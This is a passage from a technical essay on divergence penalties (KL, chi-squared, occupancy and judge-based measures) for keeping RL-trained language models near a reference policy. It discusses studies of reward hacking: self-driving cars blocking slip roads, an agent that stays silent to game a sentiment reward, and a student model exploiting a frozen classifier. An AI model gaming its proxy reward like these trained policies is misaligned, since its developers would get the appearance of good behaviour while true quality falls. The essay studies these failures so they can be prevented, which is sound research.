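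The chance that the agent takes the action at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^1000, which rises from about 10% to 99%. With a limit of 0.01 nats per step, which TRPO used for a single update, the chance could still reach 98%.

### A budget for the whole episode

A defender of KL can answer that the developer should have added up the KL over all 1,000 steps, which gives 14.7 nats and is not negligible. The KL between the two policies' outcomes is only 2.3 nats, because there are only two outcomes and their probabilities went from about 10% and 90% to about 99% and 1%.

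The KL over whole episodes is never smaller than the KL over outcomes because of the data-processing inequality, which also applied to the dose in the painkiller example. The rest of the episode's KL comes from how often and when the agent takes the irreversible action. If the episode ends the first time the agent takes it, the policies have fewer steps in which to differ, and the total falls from 14.7 to 2.9 nats, still above the 2.3 nats for outcomes.

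A tight enough budget for the whole episode would therefore limit every outcome, including those nobody has thought of. To keep the chance of the irreversible action below 20%, a developer could allow 0.05 nats per episode.

That budget allows almost no harmless change. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it comes to 0.00005 nats per step. If the agent chooses between two equally good phrasings at each step, training could raise the probability of one of them only from 50% to 50.5%. The harmless rewording in the painkiller example (run X) used 2.46 nats, about fifty times the whole budget.

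Looser KL budgets protect the true reward very little. If the reference policy reaches an outcome with probability q, making that outcome certain takes a KL of only ln(1/q) over outcomes. A budget of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token reply, which is enough to make an outcome with a probability of 0.7% certain. With 14.7 nats, a policy can do the same for an outcome with a probability of one in two million.

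Penalising only the KL over outcomes would let the policy reword its outputs freely, but it would also let the policy produce, without penalty, any harmful outcome missing from the developer's list.

### When a small KL buys a large reward

The argument for an episode budget depends on the assumption that a small KL prevents large changes in what matters. A small KL does prevent large changes in probabilities, but average reward can still change a lot, because a very rare output with an enormous reward can dominate the average.

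Suppose an output has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy, and a fault in the reward model gives it a proxy reward of a million. Training raises its probability to 0.001 and lowers all the others slightly. The average proxy reward rises by 1,000. The KL over whole replies is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats, so even a strict KL budget per episode would allow the change. The policy behaves as before in 999 replies out of 1,000, so the true reward, the one the designers care about, hardly changes unless the new output is disastrous.

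*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can happen whenever the reward has a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

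The proof moves probability to scores above a threshold t until their total probability is c/t. Those scores all exceed t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. Raising t shrinks c/t but increases the logarithm, and the shape of the tail determines which effect is larger. The table shows the KL from raising the average reward by at least 10 under two kinds of tail.

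| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL if the old chance was 1/t³ | KL if the old chance was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, a policy can achieve the same gain with less and less KL by shifting probability to rarer, larger scores, while with the exponential tail the required KL levels off at 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL limits the gain in average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

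The result applies to policies if actions have fixed effects and the reward depends only on the final state. Both conditions hold for a language model writing a single reply, because each token is added to the text and the reward model scores the finished text. The reference policy's rewards must also be heavy-tailed and have a finite average. Then, for any target M, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above M. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

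A language model can produce only finitely many texts of limited length, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training would produce one. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the details of training. In the example above, a policy that maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1 would give the faulty output practically every time, rather than with a probability of 0.001, because the reward of a million far exceeds the KL penalty of 27.6 nats.

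They consider failure likely when developers cap the KL at a fixed value. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits a fault in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use more KL, so under a cap the policy must use less elsewhere. It can do this partly by letting its ordinary replies slip back towards the reference policy's quality, which lowers the proxy reward only slightly when the exploits supply nearly all of it. They argue this informally and did not test it in training.

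Other ways of selecting for a high proxy reward, such as choosing at random among outputs that score above a threshold, have the same weakness. If the error in the proxy is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually leaves the average true quality the same as it was without selection, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error.

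Kwa and colleagues state that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. The last step of their printed proof is circular, but the result follows easily when both tails fall faster than any exponential. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(proxy/β), which is e^(error/β) times e^(true/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the first factor doesn't change the average true reward, which is therefore the same as if the policy had been trained on the true reward alone.

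Independence between the proxy's errors and true quality is a strong assumption. The paper's counterexample shows that the result can fail without it, even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In the counterexample, true quality follows a bell curve around zero. The proxy is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs, but has normally distributed errors for those in the middle. The highest-scoring outputs are then mediocre ones with large errors, so as the score threshold for selecting outputs rises, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to zero.

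### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but text written by a language model is the more relevant test because training starts from it.

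Samples of this size provide little information about an output with a probability of 10⁻¹², so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed for attacking chatbots. The best text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A policy with the same KL would gain far more reward by favouring the best of its ordinary replies. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it cannot rule out a worse fault.

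These reward models do not appear to have the problem that the theorem describes, but true reward still fell as training continued in the experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, as in their counterexample.

A developer who controls the reward can avoid heavy tails by bounding it. If a program marks answers 0 or 1, for example, a KL of 0.02 nats limits the change in average reward to 0.1, by Pinsker's inequality. But capping a reward can be harmful. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

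The faulty output in the example adds a million to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.02 to KL, because chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the new probability, divided by the old probability, here (0.001)²/10⁻¹². If the chi-squared penalty is scaled to match the KL penalty for small changes (a factor of 0.5, against β = 1 for KL), the best policy would raise that output's probability only to one in a million, and the average proxy reward would rise by 1.

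### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property of chi-squared to derive a guarantee about true reward. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits, because designers usually choose a proxy that tracks their real goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

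Their traffic simulation shows how this happens. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the designers want short journeys for everyone. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, in ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the cars trained on average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their driving did not reflect this behaviour.

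Because the correlation is an average, it can be high even if the proxy is badly wrong in a few situations. In the painkiller example, the flawed reward model scores the dangerous reply highest, so the correlation on that question is negative and the proxy fails the test. The same reward model could pass easily if the correlation were taken over thousands of questions.

Their theorem compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Write μ for the occupancy measure of the trained policy and μ₀ for that of the base policy. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

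$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}\Big)$$

The proof separates the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) times the square root of chi-squared. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

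For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If chi-squared is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If chi-squared is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

The bound also gives the right answer for the faulty output with a reward of a million. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus the error from that one output, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is then 0.71. The proxy gain of 1,000, measured in standard deviations of the proxy, and the penalty term are both 707, so the guaranteed gain is zero, which matches the policy's actual gain in true reward.

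The theorem applies only if the trained policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems, for every value of r, in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. A cautious developer would then stay with the base policy and miss the improvement. In addition, nobody can measure r without access to the true reward. If a learned reward has a mean squared error of at most 20% of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 0.8, but estimating that error still requires trustworthy labels.

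### Why the actions alone are not enough

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the glucose level, so it reflects the drift.

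Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average f-divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward, however the developer scales it. In their counterexample, which resembles the irreversible action, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from one situation to a worse one that the proxy rates as better. The trained policy doubles that chance. If the chance goes from 1% to 2% with a discount factor of 0.99, the KL in the first situation is only 0.004 nats, but the policy spends a third more time in the worse one. With longer tasks and smaller chances, the KL per step shrinks towards zero while the shift in occupancy stays about the same.

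This does not contradict the data-processing inequality. The theorem shows that for a given penalty, there is a task long enough to defeat it. The penalty is an average over steps, while the total over an episode would keep growing with the length of the task.

### Estimating occupancy

A complicated policy might reach too many situations to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They train it on situations and actions from both policies to output a number d that is high for those typical of the trained policy. With perfect training, d equals the logarithm of μ/μ₀.

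Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), then subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward at each step:

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

Here R̃ is the proxy reward, χ̂² is the discriminator's estimate of the chi-squared divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem suggests a λ of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. If the trained policy visits a situation twenty times as often as the base policy, e^d is 20. A KL penalty would use the logarithm of that ratio, about 3. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

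The penalty's accuracy depends on the discriminator. Because the discriminator learns from samples, its estimate of the ratio can be badly wrong for situations that one policy rarely visits, and those ratios dominate the chi-squared divergence.

### Results by environment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The first two were traffic control and glucose control. The third was a simulated pandemic in which the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the plants look watered. The fifth was language-model training, where a large reward model substituted for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy.

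The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. Occupancy here covers both situations and actions.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
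| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. Glucose control gives the clearest evidence for measuring occupancy, since the action penalties did not improve on the base policy, while both occupancy penalties achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered in glucose control but mattered a great deal in the tomato grid. There, the occupancy chi-squared penalty beat training on the true reward, which is therefore not an upper limit on performance.

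Comparing only situations, without actions, gave less consistent results. It produced the best pandemic results, −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared. In traffic, the chi-squared version reached −2.18, well behind the ordinary penalty on actions, and the KL version varied enormously between runs. What the occupancy measure includes can therefore matter more than the choice of divergence.

For the language model, the gap between chi-squared and KL was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. This is only weak evidence that chi-squared gives a higher reward, although its runs varied less.

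All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but in practice a developer has to choose the strength without seeing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also plotted results for other strengths and found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range, which may be the more useful advantage.

### When occupancy adds nothing for language models

The table has no occupancy results for the language model because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. If the prompt is the situation and the whole reply is a single action, the policy does not affect which situations arise. Every f-divergence between occupancy measures then equals the same divergence between the reply probabilities, averaged over prompts.

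One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL between occupancy measures still equals the discounted sum of the KLs at each token. Their proof requires that each action has a fixed effect and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text meets both conditions because a partial reply records every token that led to it. Their token-level proof covers only KL.

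In the painkiller example, the harmless run X and the dangerous run Y both have an occupancy chi-squared of about 15, so occupancy cannot distinguish them.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once language models act over many turns or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a situation. If it is the complete transcript, including every tool's response, the KLs remain equal even when the tools behave randomly, because both policies face the same tools and the probabilities of the tools' responses cancel in the ratio. The KLs differ when many transcripts lead to the same situation, for instance if the situation is the content of a company's database after the agent has finished. The occupancy measure then depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it, though someone still has to decide that the database is what matters.

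### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument for chi-squared divergence on the data used to learn the reward. It studies models that learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, in which the reference policy wrote all the replies.

Chi-squared limits how much less accurate the fitted reward can be on a new policy's replies. If the fitted reward's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's replies is e, its average error on the new policy's replies is at most e√(1 + χ²). For run X or run Y, an error of 0.1 could grow to as much as 0.4. KL gives no such limit. In the example of the faulty output, the root-mean-square error was 1 under the reference policy, and the average error under the new policy was 1,000 at a KL of 0.02.

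χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one. The z term comes from chi-squared and the logarithm from KL, which gives the mixture of the two mentioned earlier. χPO also clips very large differences in z + log z between the two replies in a pair.

Replacing the KL penalty with the mixed penalty greatly lowers the limit on how much more likely a reply can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under KL can multiply a reply's probability by up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 21, up to a constant factor.

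The guarantee compares the policy that χPO learns with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}},\qquad C(\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

C is 1 for the reference policy itself, so with enough data χPO cannot do much worse than the model it started from. If a policy always gives a reply that the reference gives 5% of the time, its C is 20, and χPO needs about twenty times as much data to match it as to match the reference. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the largest C of any policy the network could represent, which can be extremely large.

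The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the sigmoid rule that DPO uses, that the network can represent the best policy, and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a known range. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. To get the rate above, a developer has to choose β using C(π*), which is unknown in practice. Choosing β without it gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

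### A worked comparison with DPO

One example has four possible replies. The reference policy gives a decent reply half the time and a useless one almost all the rest. The other two replies, one excellent and one worthless, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. There is a fair chance that neither rare reply appears in the data, and the fitted reward can then fail to distinguish them.

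If n = 1,000, β = 0.05, and the fitted reward is 1 for the worthless rare reply and 0.5 for the decent one, the KL formula gives the worthless reply a probability of 96%. The mixed penalty gives it 0.5% and the decent reply 99%.

A stronger KL penalty fixes most of the problem in this case. With β at about 0.145, the decent reply gets 94% of the probability. The simple example mostly shows that a bad choice of β does more harm under KL, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every choice of β.

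Their experiments are consistent with that interpretation. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
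| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty. The χPO models stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL. A comparison at equal KL would show whether chi-squared also gives better results for the same amount of change.

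### The price of chi-squared

A chi-squared penalty limits a useful discovery as strongly as an exploit. Suppose the reference model finds the correct proof of a theorem once in a million attempts, and a correct proof earns a reward of 1. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the best policy gives the correct proof 99.8% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty scaled to match the KL penalty for small changes, the best policy gives it about twice in 100,000 attempts. A policy that always found the proof would have a chi-squared divergence of about a million but a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats.

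A chi-squared penalty is therefore most useful when the reference policy is already capable and training only needs to make its good behaviour more common. It suits a chatbot that has learned from good example answers better than a reasoning model that has to find solutions it almost never produced before. The reference still has to be a good standard of behaviour, and a later section explains how KL can fail when the reference only predicts what people would do.

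A developer could train in rounds and make each round's result the next reference policy. In the proof example, each round could multiply the success rate by about 21, so five rounds would be enough to raise it from one in a million to near certainty. An exploit with the same starting probability and proxy reward would spread just as fast. But the rounds give people a chance to check the model's new behaviour and label fresh replies before the exploit becomes common. Huang and colleagues note that methods that keep collecting feedback during training suffer less from reward errors, but that this feedback is expensive and often impractical to gather.

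## Whether a model can serve as the distance measure

Measures based on meaning or outcomes need a way to decide which outputs count as alike. People can't do that for every reply in a training run, but a developer could use a model to do it. Nearly every measure described so far already depends partly on a model, since even KL needs a reference model's probabilities.

### Five roles and six tests

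| Role of the model | What the developer computes | Distance it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reference probabilities | The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each sampled reply | KL |
| Source of embeddings | The cheapest way to move probability between outputs, with costs taken from the embeddings | Wasserstein |
| Trained classifier | How well the model can tell old outputs from new ones | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon |
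| Judge | How often each policy gives each answer, when outputs that mean or do the same count as one answer | KL, or another f-divergence, over answers |
| Compressor | The extra length of new outputs in a code built for old ones, or how far one text shortens another | KL, or compression distance |

A measure built in any of these ways should pass six tests:

- It is zero only when the two policies behave in the same way.
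- It is consistent across triples, so that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
- It gives training a usable signal.
- It is cheap enough to compute on every batch.
- It does not depend on the policy being trained, which could otherwise reduce its measured change by altering the measure.
- It stays accurate when training searches for changes that the measure misses.

Yao and colleagues use their experiments to derive more specific criteria for the training signal. The limit should follow the actual shift in probabilities, the weight on each token's gradient should stay bounded even for rare tokens, and the correction should grow smoothly as the policy moves away.

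Developers use ordinary KL even though it fails the test on triples. It does well on signal and compute, and a frozen reference model makes it independent of the policy. The failure on triples matters more when the reference model is itself an imitation of something else.

### A reference model that only predicts people

A language model's reference policy is largely a predictor of what people would write. A KL penalty keeps the trained policy near this predictor, but the developer usually wants it to stay near what people would actually write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, shows that a policy can stay near the predictor and still do things people would not.

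Suppose people never take a certain action, and a predictor trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL of the people from the predictor is only 0.005, so the predictor looks excellent. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has a KL of zero from the predictor but an infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

That agent still misbehaves only once in 200 times. The paper's main theorem allows a much larger departure. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages over every computable theory of how people act. A theory that takes n bits to write as a program gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For each theory there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The data so far fit both theories equally well, because the event has not occurred.

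The second theory's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra bits describe the event, the reward, a search procedure and a number that depends on the target reward and the history. The predictor must therefore give the high-reward policy a share of at least 2^(−Δ), and an agent that adopts the policy after the event has

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{predictor})\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats}$$

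If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats, no matter how long the agent acts. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action. More training data hardly helps. It only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem matters only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour, and the agent is capable enough to find such a policy. No computer can run the ideal predictor. Like the result about heavy-tailed reward errors, the theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the KL budget, but not that training would reach it.

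Total variation does worse than KL here. The paper proves that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference perfectly imitates the trusted people. With such a reference, a finite KL would at least rule out any action those people never take.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the model without that training wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. They had found a fixed KL penalty hard to tune, so they built a network that cannot exceed a set KL budget over a whole 256-token episode.

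With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. The first few silences used most of the KL. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence from the pattern in the transcript, so staying silent added very little KL. Agents with a budget of 10 nats managed to do this only some of the time.

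A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if it occurs in about one in 22,000 of the reference model's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents' conversations are further from real ones than from the imitating model's. Their guess about teachers is plausible, but they did not measure it.

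Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but the share of silent replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect a predictor into a simple pattern with little total KL. It does not test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

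Unlike Cohen's cautious reference, which lets a harmful change through, an overconfident learned reference can be too strict and block a harmless one. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied references that predict a bell curve over continuous actions. As the predicted variance shrinks towards zero, the KL and its gradients grow without bound and training becomes unstable. If the policy and the reference have the same variance and their mean actions differ by 0.1, the KL is 0.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 5 at a variance of 0.001.

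### A reference that asks for help

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a pessimistic predictor as the remedy. The predictor gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory that remains plausible given the data. Suppose three such theories give a strange action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, and each gives the rest to the normal action. The pessimistic predictor then gives the strange action 0 and the normal one 0.98. The remaining 0.02 is the probability of asking a person for help.

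If the set contains the true description of the trusted people, the predictor never gives an action more probability than they do. The agent's KL from the predictor is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so a budget on its KL from the predictor also limits its KL from the people. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for dropping descriptions is low enough. An earlier theorem shows that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite, so requests eventually become rare.

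The obstacle is computational, because the method has to weigh every theory in its class and nobody knows how to approximate it well with neural networks. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues would not rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there were a strong argument that it covers all the relevant theories.

The approach also confines an agent to things people might do. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, one commenter objects that people can sensibly reward curing malaria even if the steps towards it are unlike anything they would do themselves. This is a real drawback, and the paper says the method could limit superhuman performance.

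### Classifiers that tell old outputs from new

Suppose a classifier has to guess which of two policies wrote an output, and each policy wrote half of them. The best guess is the policy that gives the output the higher probability, so the accuracy of a perfect classifier is

$$\tfrac12\sum_y\max\big(P(y),Q(y)\big)=\frac{1+D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)}{2}$$

In the four-word example, the total variation is 0.92 for both the kitten policy and the table policy, so the classifier's accuracy is 96% in both cases. Scoring the classifier's predicted probabilities by their logarithms gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, and averaging its log-odds over the new policy's outputs gives KL.

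A trained classifier can't be more accurate than a perfect one, so an estimate of total variation based on its accuracy can only be too low. A badly trained classifier can score 50% on two very different policies, wrongly indicating no change. A developer who has both versions of a model can compute the exact probabilities, so a classifier mostly adds error. A classifier is useful when the probabilities are missing, as with the occupancy ratios that Laidlaw and colleagues estimated, or a rival company's model that returns only text.

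Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a classifier in this second way. They trained small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat by rewarding replies that a classifier rated as typical of the teacher. Rewarding similarity to a teacher is the reverse of penalizing movement away from an old model, but both train a model to get a favorable score from the classifier. When they froze the classifier, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when they kept updating the classifier alongside the student.

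They also compared this method with ordinary supervised training on the teacher's replies. The supervised student shared more word sequences with the teacher but got lower scores from GPT-4o, which is further evidence against counting shared words.

Retraining the classifier solves one problem but makes the measure depend on the policy. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal score for a reply is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. If the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student does the opposite, A scores ln 16, or 2.77, higher than B. Once the student matches the teacher, the gap is zero, so the same reply earns a different reward at different points in training.

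The solution is to take half of the student replies in each classifier batch from earlier versions of the student. If those versions gave A and B equally often, the gap of 2.77 falls to 2.01, and the score changes less with the latest update. Mixing in older replies raised scores by 1 to 2 percentage points over using only fresh ones, and the number of times the classifier's accuracy on new replies dipped below 50% fell from six to one.

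### Choosing what the model can detect

A classifier may separate two policies by some trivial habit, such as spacing. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in image generation by giving the classifier only the features that a frozen, pretrained network extracts from each image. The paper uses the classifier's log-odds as a reward for looking like real images, and keeps a KL penalty to the base model. In one model, this reduced a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images from 9.38 to 2.62.

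They prove that the ideal result is the smallest KL change that gives the generated images the same distribution of features as real ones. The KL penalty keeps whatever the features do not capture as it was in the base model. If a developer replaced KL with a distance between features, changes that the features miss would not be penalized.

Token embeddings have a similar limitation as a distance measure. The distance between two tokens' embeddings can be small for exactly the substitutions that change a reply's meaning most, as with "six" and "two" in the painkiller replies. A frozen embedding table takes little compute to use, does not depend on the policy and gives distances that obey the triangle inequality. It is a reasonable source of rough similarity between words, but a poor way to tell whether two replies give the same advice.

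### A judge that groups answers

A judge model can compare whole replies. If it treats "cat" and "kitten" as the same answer, KL over answers is 0 for the kitten policy and 3.49 nats for the table policy, as in the earlier calculation with categories.

When outputs with the same meaning are grouped together, rewording adds nothing to the penalty, so a developer can raise β without suppressing harmless changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) illustrates why that might help. It argues that when the reward depends only on a majority vote over final answers, a token-level KL penalty favours changing the short answer over the long reasoning, because each changed token adds to the penalty.

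The cost of grouping is that the policy may move freely wherever the judge finds no difference. Inside a group, nothing opposes the reward, so the best policy gives all of the group's probability to its highest-scoring member. Between groups, the formula is

$$\pi^*(g)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(g)\,e^{\,r_{\max}(g)/\beta}$$

where r_max(g) is the highest reward in group g. For the painkiller replies, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, it gives:

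| Judge's grouping | A: every six hours | B: four times a day | C: every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary KL) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| A with B | 0 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| A with C, by mistake | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A correct grouping halves the probability of the dangerous reply, C, because the policy can gain reward by harmless rewording, but a mistaken grouping makes C nearly certain. With the mistaken grouping, C still has a 95% probability however large β is. Adding back a KL penalty within groups, half as strong as the one between them, lowers that probability only to 70%.

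The judge's worst errors matter more than its average accuracy. If the judge misses the wrong dose in one phrasing out of a thousand, the error would hardly affect its score on an ordinary test, but training would move the policy towards that phrasing if the reward favoured it.

### Deciding which answers are the same

One common way to group replies is by entailment, where a model puts two replies together only if it judges that each follows from the other. A strict judge would separate painkiller replies A and B, because "every six hours" implies four times a day, but someone could take a tablet four times a day with all four before noon. A looser judge would group them, so the developer has to decide how much difference to ignore.

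With any tolerance, a judge can treat A as the same as B and B as the same as C, but A as different from C. If it treats dosing intervals as the same when they are no more than half an hour apart, a policy can go from six hours to two in eight steps, with no change measured at any step. Comparing every version with the original reference would catch this, but comparing each version with the previous one would not. If the software instead merges any two groups that share a member, all nine intervals end up in one group.

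A program can do the grouping in the simplest case. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) study language models that operate web pages in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They add up the probabilities of all outputs that carry out the same action, such as two ways of writing the same database query, and define their KL penalty over actions. KL over tokens then splits into a part for the action and a part for the wording, much as it split between dose and wording for the painkiller replies. But each action in their main experiments was a single token, so there was nothing to merge and the benefit of grouping remains untested.

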